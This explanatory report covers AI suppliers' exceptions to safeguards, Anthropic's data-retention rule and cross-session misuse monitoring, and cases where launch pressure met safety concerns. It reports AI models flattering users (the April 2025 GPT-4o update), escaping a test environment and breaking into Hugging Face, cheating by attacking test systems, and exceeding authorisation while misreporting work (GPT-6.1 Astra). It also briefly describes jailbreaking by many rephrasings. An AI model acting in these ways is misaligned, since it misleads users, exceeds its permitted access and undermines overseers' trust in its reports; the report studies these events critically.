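AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described an early user, a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and whose application for an exception Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter could not see Anthropic's reasons but inferred that published research and a link to a real organisation had counted in the researcher's favour. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a brief email to an applicant at Fintable, Anthropic said it had adjusted the account's safeguards for the uses described and that basic penetration testing would "no longer be blocked by default".

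Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence, whereas Bell had no evidence to strengthen. Approved users still may not use Claude for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data, and the rest of the usage policy still applies. Approval does not lift the biology safeguards. It also covers only the organisation's own security work, so a firm must apply separately to serve clients.

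Sales staff used to have a larger part in this. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form from April 2026, excluded organisations with zero data retention and referred them to their sales representative. In mid-2026 Anthropic also told customers with sales-managed accounts to contact their representative. Everyone now applies through one online portal, but account teams are still involved in exemptions from data retention. Anthropic normally requires members of the programme to let it retain their data, but organisations with an exemption can join for internal work without doing so. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock currently need an exemption to join, and Anthropic tells them to ask their account team about it.

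Biologists waited longer for a comparable programme. Anthropic was still setting one up with the US government in August 2026. The result was the Life Sciences Verification Program, which was open by invitation only in September, according to IntuitionLabs. Vetted organisations can now use Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for biology and cybersecurity, through the two programmes.

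### How OpenAI and Google compare

OpenAI's biology programme, like Microsoft's, starts with the customer relationship. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, so an independent biologist without one does not qualify, even with excellent credentials. Institutions request an application from their account representative, and OpenAI then considers their biosafety controls, security controls and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, which have both beneficial and harmful applications, but the models still block help with weapons. OpenAI's usage policies still apply, and the company continues to monitor for abuse.

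Google ties one exception to the type of contract. If customers accepted the standard online terms, Google may log their suspicious prompts to most of its own models for up to 90 days, and its employees may read them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, usually a negotiated contract with a larger organisation, are exempt from this logging by default and don't have to apply or give a reason. The public terms don't link the exemption to a customer's trustworthiness, so the case for a commercial motive is stronger here than it is for Microsoft.

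An important customer that can easily get an exception for an ordinary model may still have to justify one for a more dangerous or advanced model. Google may log prompts and responses for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of its own model, even for customers with a Master Agreement, although the logs stay inside the customer's environment and Google's staff are not allowed to read them. For the advanced Anthropic and OpenAI models that Google resells, including every version of Fable and Mythos, it logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Customers who want an exemption need approval from the company that made the model, and Google tells them to start with the Google Cloud account team. Microsoft likewise warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off monitoring.

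### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

In 2024 Anthropic announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". The agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design and use, censorship and malicious cyber operations. It also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in its safety framework for models that did not need stricter protections.

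The current clause is broader. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to agree on different rules with some government bodies, to suit their public role and legal authority, if Anthropic judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate to reduce the potential harms. The clause doesn't list permitted uses, limit how capable the model may be, or set bans that every contract must keep. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates this version of the policy to 12 November 2026, but Anthropic had used the same clause before.

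The 2024 exceptions may well still be in force. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, a list of its help articles, still included one called "Exceptions to our Usage Policy" in November 2026. Anthropic has not published which agencies hold an exception or whether the old limit on models still applies.

A clause that allows exceptions does not oblige Anthropic to grant them, and the company refused when the Pentagon demanded much wider terms in 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a Semafor report that law enforcement agencies also felt stifled by the ban on surveillance. Anthropic's current policy still forbids facial recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations, so the complaints evidently did not change the public rule. They could have led to a private exception that outsiders would not know about.

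### Changing the rule for everyone

A supplier can rewrite a rule if enough customers object to it. Anthropic used to forbid users from promoting any particular candidate, party, issue or position, or lobbying officials on legislation. Its *Usage policy update* (August 2025) narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters and campaigns. The company said users had told it that the blanket ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing.

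The same update helped business customers. Anthropic requires human review and disclosure of AI use in sensitive areas such as law, finance and employment. It announced that these requirements applied only when consumers see the model's output, not to dealings between businesses. Anthropic called this a clarification and linked it to growing use by enterprises. It named user feedback as one of four reasons for the whole update, along with product changes, regulation and its enforcement priorities, so feedback is a less certain cause of this change than of the change to the political rules. Some other changes made the rules stricter, including a new section on forbidden attacks on computers and networks.

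The business change may have been partly reversed. Anthropic's current requirements cover anyone who uses Claude to recommend decisions about a specific person in certain areas, including hiring and loan approval. A company that uses Claude to rank its own job applicants must have a qualified person review the results, although it might have read the 2025 wording as exempting it.

For the political rules, the public record includes the earlier text, the later text and a reason Anthropic gave at the time, but not who complained. "Users" could mean students with free accounts or companies that spend millions, and Anthropic did not mention its sales staff. A public change still has advantages over a private exception, because small customers get the same permission as large ones, and critics can read the new rule and object to it.

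### False alarms and secrecy

Customers have a good argument for exceptions when a safeguard blocks legitimate work. Müller's software could not process notes containing phrases such as "no self-injury intentions", which psychiatrists have to record, because the filter reacted to any mention of the subject regardless of meaning. Müller had already adjusted the filters and asked for an exception. Müller also warned that the company would have to switch providers if nothing changed. Microsoft's moderator agreed that the notes were harmless and suggested ways to work around the filter, such as having clinicians check the text first. The public exchange contains no sign that the threat to leave won a concession.

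Weakening the filter for all of Azure's customers would help Müller but remove protection from people in distress who use other products built on the same models. An exception limited to verified clinicians would leave that protection in place.

The argument against exceptions is that outsiders cannot see which ones a supplier has granted. ConductAtlas objects that Anthropic's public bans, including those on weapons development and surveillance, may not apply to government customers, and that there is no public mechanism for disclosing the exceptions. Exceptions for private companies are just as hard to see. A customer with modified monitoring can check a setting in Azure to confirm that Microsoft has stopped storing its conversations, but the people its product affects cannot. Microsoft will also have fewer records for detecting misuse by that customer. The secrecy makes commercial favouritism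 hard to detect too, because outsiders cannot compare a large customer's approved application with a small customer's rejected one.

Suppliers publish few figures on how often their safeguards are wrong. The most useful one comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, a less capable model. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but wrote that the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The false alarms therefore resulted partly from the decision to release the model earlier.

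In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier after consulting experts, and in its tests the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic did not report how many of the original blocks were mistakes or how many mistakes remained, so this figure does not give a false-alarm rate. The improvement reached every user who wanted to understand a lab result, without an application or an account manager. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design gained much less, because Fable still sent their questions to Opus 5 and they had to wait for verified access.

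## Why did Anthropic change its data-retention rule for businesses?

In June 2026 Anthropic began storing what business customers sent to its most capable models, even if their contracts promised it would store nothing. Twelve weeks later it exempted some of these customers and announced a replacement for the rule. Anthropic published the rule, its reasons, a warning about the commercial risk and the terms of the exemption, so outsiders can compare the text before and after the change.

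### What a supplier misses without stored prompts

A safeguard that checks each request separately can refuse a dangerous question, but it cannot detect that the same account has asked it in 300 slightly different ways. Attackers do this hoping that one version will get through, a method called best-of-N jailbreaking. Others split a harmful project into questions that look innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect, all questions that a network administrator might ask.

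If the supplier deletes each conversation once the model has answered, it can't compare that conversation with later ones. Stolen logins are then especially hard to spot, because a thief using a bank's account looks like the bank unless the supplier knows how the bank normally behaves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company saw in 2026 involved stolen customer credentials. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Anthropic also documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

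### The 30-day rule

Anthropic had been preparing the rule for months. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, records that the company's leaders received an internal report on 29 March on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. By 5 May, Anthropic was working on "a major project" on data retention for certain future models. It had therefore given safety as its reason before there was a rule for customers to object to.

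The rule took effect on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and outputs stay in storage for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic then deletes them unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

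The rule changed nothing for customers whose data Anthropic already stored. Customers with zero data retention could either accept storage or stay on older models, where their existing terms still applied. The research firm Forrester warned clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode agreements they had negotiated and that they could not opt out. The June version of *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models under the rule, contained no exception for customers with regulatory problems.

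### Why customers objected

Within a day of the launch, Microsoft was reportedly limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. Microsoft also sells Fable 5 to its own cloud customers.

Many banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and those rules don't allow Anthropic's reviewers to see it. These firms may also have to notify all their customers and rewrite contracts if they let another company hold sensitive data. Anthropic reported that they generally accepted the case for monitoring but wanted their own staff to investigate anything flagged by it. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but their reasons are specific enough to be credible.

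Other companies feared that AI suppliers would train models on their intellectual property. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays reporting by The Information, traced this fear to the June rule. Anthropic had said it never trains on business data without explicit permission, but these customers either doubted that or wanted firmer guarantees. Some were still restricting employees' use of advanced models in mid-September, after Anthropic had announced a replacement for the rule.

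In mid-August, Anthropic published a risk report in which it called the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. In a passage quoted by Axios, it also predicted that the rule would be unpopular and saw "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Microsoft's restriction was already two months old, so part of the prediction had come true before the report came out. But the passage shows that Anthropic knew about the commercial risk, and expected competition to make it worse, while the rule was still fully in force.

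### Two announcements in two weeks

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic. It was still offering zero data retention to approved business customers, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to let it keep doing so. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions "some recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to accept data storage, and describes such requirements as conflicting with many organisations' obligations. OpenAI did not name Anthropic, but customers will have understood the comparison.

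A day later Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the 30 days of data on their own cloud infrastructure. The source said Anthropic had been working on the change for months and was developing it with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, the day it launched Fable 5.1. Its advisers included the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight of the group's members spent months on the design, working out who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated systems could access, and when a person could look at the data.

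The new system was not ready, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) called the change a reversal. That description is fair for the temporary arrangement but fits the permanent system less well, because customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack pointed out.

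### How the two systems work

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer's prompts and outputs go into a storage account the customer controls, for example on Amazon's or Google's cloud. The customer encrypts them with its own keys and decides which of its employees may open them. Automated systems then scan a moving window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that exceed their instructions.

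When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can feed these alerts into the tools it already uses to track threats. The team then reads the flagged conversations in the customer's own storage and reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). The customer's keys prevent employees of Anthropic and the cloud companies from reading the conversations, but the monitoring software can still read them. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring.

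OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also keeps the conversations on infrastructure that the customer controls and uses software to search for patterns across them. In August OpenAI was developing a second version, in which it would store the encrypted conversations and the customer would hold the keys. The main difference from Anthropic's published design is what happens after an alert. OpenAI automatically receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and may share the conversations with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

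| Arrangement | Where conversations are stored | Automated checks across sessions? | Who can read flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Yes | Approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's temporary zero retention | Nowhere | No | Nobody at Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | Yes | The customer's team |
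| Private Safety Processing with zero retention | On infrastructure the customer controls | Yes | The customer's team |

OpenAI can still withdraw these privacy terms. Under its developer documentation from late November, it can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a specific customer after written notice. It may also store conversations that its software flags and let employees read them, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI's promise is therefore weaker than its August announcement suggests, but the exception lets it investigate a customer it suspects.

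Both systems were in use in some form by December 2026. Anthropic opened a public beta (a trial version) to eligible customers on 23 November. It covered Anthropic's own developer platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and the version of Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud. Pogorelec reported that Microsoft's Foundry service was still to come. OpenAI had planned to begin its rollout in September, and by late November its documentation listed Private Safety Processing as an option, with setup instructions. Neither company has said how many customers use its system.

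### What monitoring was lost?

Anthropic had introduced the rule so that it could compare stored conversations, but under the temporary arrangement it had none from exempt customers. It could therefore miss an attack spread over several days through a stolen company login, although it still screened every request as it arrived and its usage policy still applied.

This gap lasted nearly 12 weeks before the beta opened, about as long as the original rule had applied without exceptions. In its September announcement, Anthropic promised zero retention only on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but the November version of the covered-models list shows that it widened the gap by extending the offer to Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. The offer was still open the day after the beta began.

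Anthropic limited the exemption to customers' own internal business applications, although makers of some products built on Claude could offer it to their business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. The exemption did not cover the Mythos models, and Anthropic could withdraw it, including in response to misuse. The size of the monitoring gap depends on how many customers used the exemption, a number Anthropic has not published. Some of these customers would otherwise have stayed on older Claude models with zero retention, so for them the added risk came from getting a more capable model without the new monitoring.

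Enterprise Frontier Safeguards restores automated checks across sessions but permanently removes Anthropic's staff from the review. A bank's own investigators have some advantages over Anthropic's staff, because they can ask a colleague whether a burst of suspicious network scanning was a planned test and have permission to read confidential files. But they are badly suited to investigating misuse if the bank's managers approved it or want to avoid embarrassment. In those cases, Anthropic depends on the organisation under suspicion to report honestly.

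Anthropic's staff may also lose the chance to learn from attacks. In June the company said stored data would help it defend against new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms. Under the new system, it cannot use conversations to train its classifiers, and its employees cannot read them to see how an attacker got past a filter. A customer might volunteer an example, but an attacker who targets several companies could leave only a small part of the evidence at each one. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether its software can connect suspicious activity across customers.

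Anthropic's roadmap includes a goal of building a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement. If it works well, losing the company's human reviewers will matter less, though somebody will still have to check its work for mistakes.

### A better design or a concession to competition?

Customers probably helped Anthropic find a better design. They objected to Anthropic holding and reading their data, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards addresses that objection while preserving automated monitoring. It is a stronger safeguard than the old zero-retention agreements, under which nobody could look for patterns across sessions. It may also bring more traffic under monitoring than the June rule did, if companies that avoided Fable because it required storing their data now start using it.

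The timing also makes it unlikely that Anthropic designed the system in response to OpenAI's announcement. The two announcements were 13 days apart, which is too short a time to consult more than 100 companies and agree on details with eight members of a banking group. Reuters' unnamed source, speaking a day after OpenAI's announcement, said the work had taken months. The source may have wanted to show that Anthropic was not copying OpenAI, but the banking group's account supports the same timeline.

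Competition is a more plausible explanation for the temporary exemption than the better design, which wasn't ready when the exemption began. Anthropic could have kept the 30-day rule until November and left regulated companies on older models until then. Instead, only weeks after calling storage essential, it removed the requirement for eligible customers on the day it launched a new model. OpenAI had publicly promised to continue zero retention less than two weeks before that launch.

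One possible defence is that the eligible customers were established companies that Anthropic had reason to trust, and that limiting them to internal use kept the risk small. In that case, the June rule was probably stricter than necessary for them. Alternatively, Anthropic may have still thought these customers needed monitoring, but accepted some risk to keep or win their business. Anthropic did not include an assessment of the added risk in its announcement, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

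Customer pressure and competition are also difficult to separate. Microsoft limited its use of Fable 5 in June, long before OpenAI previewed its new system, and a bank whose regulators forbid outside storage would have objected even if Anthropic had no rivals. But OpenAI was already offering zero retention in June, so dissatisfied customers could switch to it throughout the dispute. If every leading supplier had required storage, some customers would probably have accepted it and others would probably have pressed all the suppliers for a design like the present one.

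The most useful missing evidence is when Anthropic decided to grant the temporary exemption and what reasons it recorded that day. The case that OpenAI forced the decision would be weaker if Anthropic made it in July after reviewing the risk for particular customers, and stronger if Anthropic made it in late August and justified it by the accounts at stake. Anthropic could also publish how many attacks it detected between June and September that it would have missed without stored conversations, and how often its reviewers caught something the software had misjudged. The more such attacks there were, the more protection the exemption gave up. For the permanent system, outside testers could stage the same attack under both designs and compare how often each leads to a correct response.

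Anthropic's account managers probably heard many of the complaints first. The company sends questions about zero data retention to its sales team, and *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the page where companies request access, refers them to their account team for more information. No published record shows how account managers passed those complaints on, whether they asked for the exemption, or whether their pay depended on the customers who received it.

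## Have launch dates and user figures outweighed safety concerns?

A launch date or a target for daily users can affect a safety decision without anyone asking for a concession, whereas in the data-retention dispute customers told Anthropic what they wanted changed. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, and their outcomes differ. In April 2025 the company released a ChatGPT update even though some of its testers thought something was wrong with it. In September 2026, shortly before its developer conference, it cancelled a new flagship model that had done badly in safety tests.

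### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model, in May 2024. Its safety team had a new procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that OpenAI compressed these checks into one week. The company's leaders had set the launch date, and invitations to a launch party had gone out before the checks began. One source said, "We basically failed at the process," and three people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could keep its date.

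Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed representative of the team responsible for the checks said that it had completed all of them on a compressed timetable, and that this was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI's own staff thus confirmed that the launch date shortened the checks, but whether this made them worse remains in dispute.

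The launch date may not have changed the result. The checks looked for severe dangers, which a 2024 model probably did not pose, so a longer test might have cleared it too. But OpenAI could not have known that when it planned the launch party. If testers had found something alarming on the last day, they would have had to ask executives to call off a public event. The original test schedule would show how much time the testers lost, since they got a week but might have planned for a month or only ten days.

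OpenAI did postpone GPT-4o's new voice functions until the autumn for more safety tests, which disappointed users who had expected them at once. Releasing the rest of the model let the company keep its launch date while still taking some precautions. OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's developer conference, which suggests that rivalry influenced the choice of date but does not prove it.

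In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, rather than the months they once had, and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. This probably explains some of the change, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated tests measure only what somebody thought to include, and later that month OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively, a problem its tests had missed.

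### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to an updated GPT-4o. The new version praised people extravagantly, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually good evidence because the company itself describes a warning from its testers, its decision to release the update anyway and its reason.

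The fault began in training. OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially concluded that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

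The automated tests before launch gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The group seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch thought its behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions alone were enough reason to withhold it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

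*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users of this version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. This return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users.

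The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy but never recorded it in the formal test results. The difference matters because executives can more easily dismiss a vague feeling than a named fault that the company had already told its model to avoid.

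Users complained immediately, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH and return to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. The return to GG has attracted less attention than the release of HH, although HH was in general use for only a few days.

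The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in this period. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters did not link all the cases to one version of the model, and the cases do not show how many of these people would have been safe with a less flattering one.

OpenAI's spokeswoman Hannah Wong defended the attention to returning users by saying that people come back to something useful. People also come back to something compulsive, and the metric counts both kinds of return equally. In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had begun a study that included a month-long trial with 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use it more, so the study does not prove that heavy use caused harm, but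 a product team trying to raise daily use will still count the users who are doing worst as successes.

OpenAI promised afterwards to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B tests looked good.

### GPT-4o's return and the "Code Orange"

In August 2025 OpenAI removed the older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning and replaced them with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some people complained that the change had disrupted how they worked, while others felt they had lost a companion. Three days after the launch, Altman said that GPT-4o would return. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that OpenAI restored it for paying users, some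 of whom had been cancelling their subscriptions.

The decision to restore the model is weaker evidence of an overruled warning than the April update, because nobody has described a safety team that objected to bringing it back. Altman explained that people relied on the old models in their work and that removing them so suddenly was a mistake. Platformer similarly argued that users deserve months of notice before losing a model, unless it could cause a catastrophe. A person in distress might also suffer if a chatbot they depended on disappeared overnight.

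Even so, OpenAI restored GPT-4o although it already knew the model flattered users, and the people most attached to it were probably among those it suited least. In October 2025, a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, but OpenAI did not have that result when it made its decision in August. It could still have compromised then, for example by bringing GPT-4o back for a fixed period while helping users move to GPT-5.

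The commercial motive is much clearer in a message Turley sent to all employees two months later, in October. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four people who had access to the message, report that he declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

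Around the same time, OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT, and Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The memo shows that OpenAI had a numerical growth target while it knew of this risk, but not that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach the target. OpenAI said an update that October had made the model better at recognising distress.

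### The dispute over adult content

In October 2025 Altman also announced on X that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The plan would have reversed a 2021 rule that forbade developers to use OpenAI's models for adult content. The company had made that rule after staff argued over Replika, an app whose users formed intense and often sexual relationships with AI companions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Altman gave his employees no notice of the announcement. He also suggested that the feature would increase growth and revenue.

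OpenAI had introduced a council of advisers on wellbeing hours before the post. When it briefed the advisers in January 2026, they all opposed the plan. They expected erotic chats to encourage emotional dependency and thought minors would get around the age check. One adviser, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming a bond with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them it intended to go ahead.

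OpenAI's age-check software also had serious problems, at times classifying about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would let in about 12 million of them.

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for OpenAI's products, had also told colleagues she opposed the feature. OpenAI fired her in early 2026. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders cannot determine why she was fired, and the timing alone does not show retaliation. Whatever the reason, her firing may have made colleagues who shared her view more careful about saying so, which is why formal protection for staff who object matters.

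OpenAI first planned to launch erotic chats in ChatGPT in December 2025, then in early 2026. In March it shelved the plan without setting a new date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. Engineers had found it hard to make the models produce legal sexual material without also producing illegal scenarios. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The company said it would first research the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

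The safety objections prevailed here, helped by financial concerns. OpenAI continued after its advisers' unanimous vote in January and stopped only once engineers were struggling and investors had doubts, so the vote alone was evidently not enough. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. If so, the outcome depended on erotica being a small market, and the same warnings might not have stopped a feature expected to earn billions.

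### Astra and the model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's most expensive acts of restraint came in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, models it was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the incident. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

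OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning.

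OpenAI did use the time. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, but these tests address the failure that caused the Hugging Face break-in.

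OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it reported its work to users (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

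This decision resembled the one in April 2025 in some ways, but it had the opposite result. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at something customers would notice, and its faults concerned its behaviour rather than the risk of helping criminals. After the flattery episode, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to stop a launch, and this time it did. The warning was also easier to act on because formal tests had measured the problem, whereas in 2025 the testers had only their impressions to set against the user figures.

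OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. In June the US government had forced Anthropic to take two new models offline days after their launch. At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Another break-in could have led to harsher limits. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the August pause.

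A company can also gain attention by calling its product dangerous. The Decoder made this point about GPT-2, a much weaker model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full in 2019. Saying that a model has "Critical" hacking ability does, in a way, advertise it. But seeking attention explains the announcements better than the pause in training, which gave OpenAI nothing to sell.

### What the delays cost, and how customers reacted

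OpenAI wrote in August that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. The best figure it published is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The length of the delay is also uncertain, because outsiders have no planned date to compare with 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the timing of Astra's release had already been unclear. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals, but did not say how much of that was due to the safety work.

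Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra wasted whatever OpenAI had spent on it and left a short gap at the top of its range. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). In the meantime, customers could still buy a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old when OpenAI dropped its successor. OpenAI also had a new line of always-on agents to present, called "dots", and added a section on them to its GPT-6 Astra safety report the day after it confirmed the cancellation (OpenAI, 2026).

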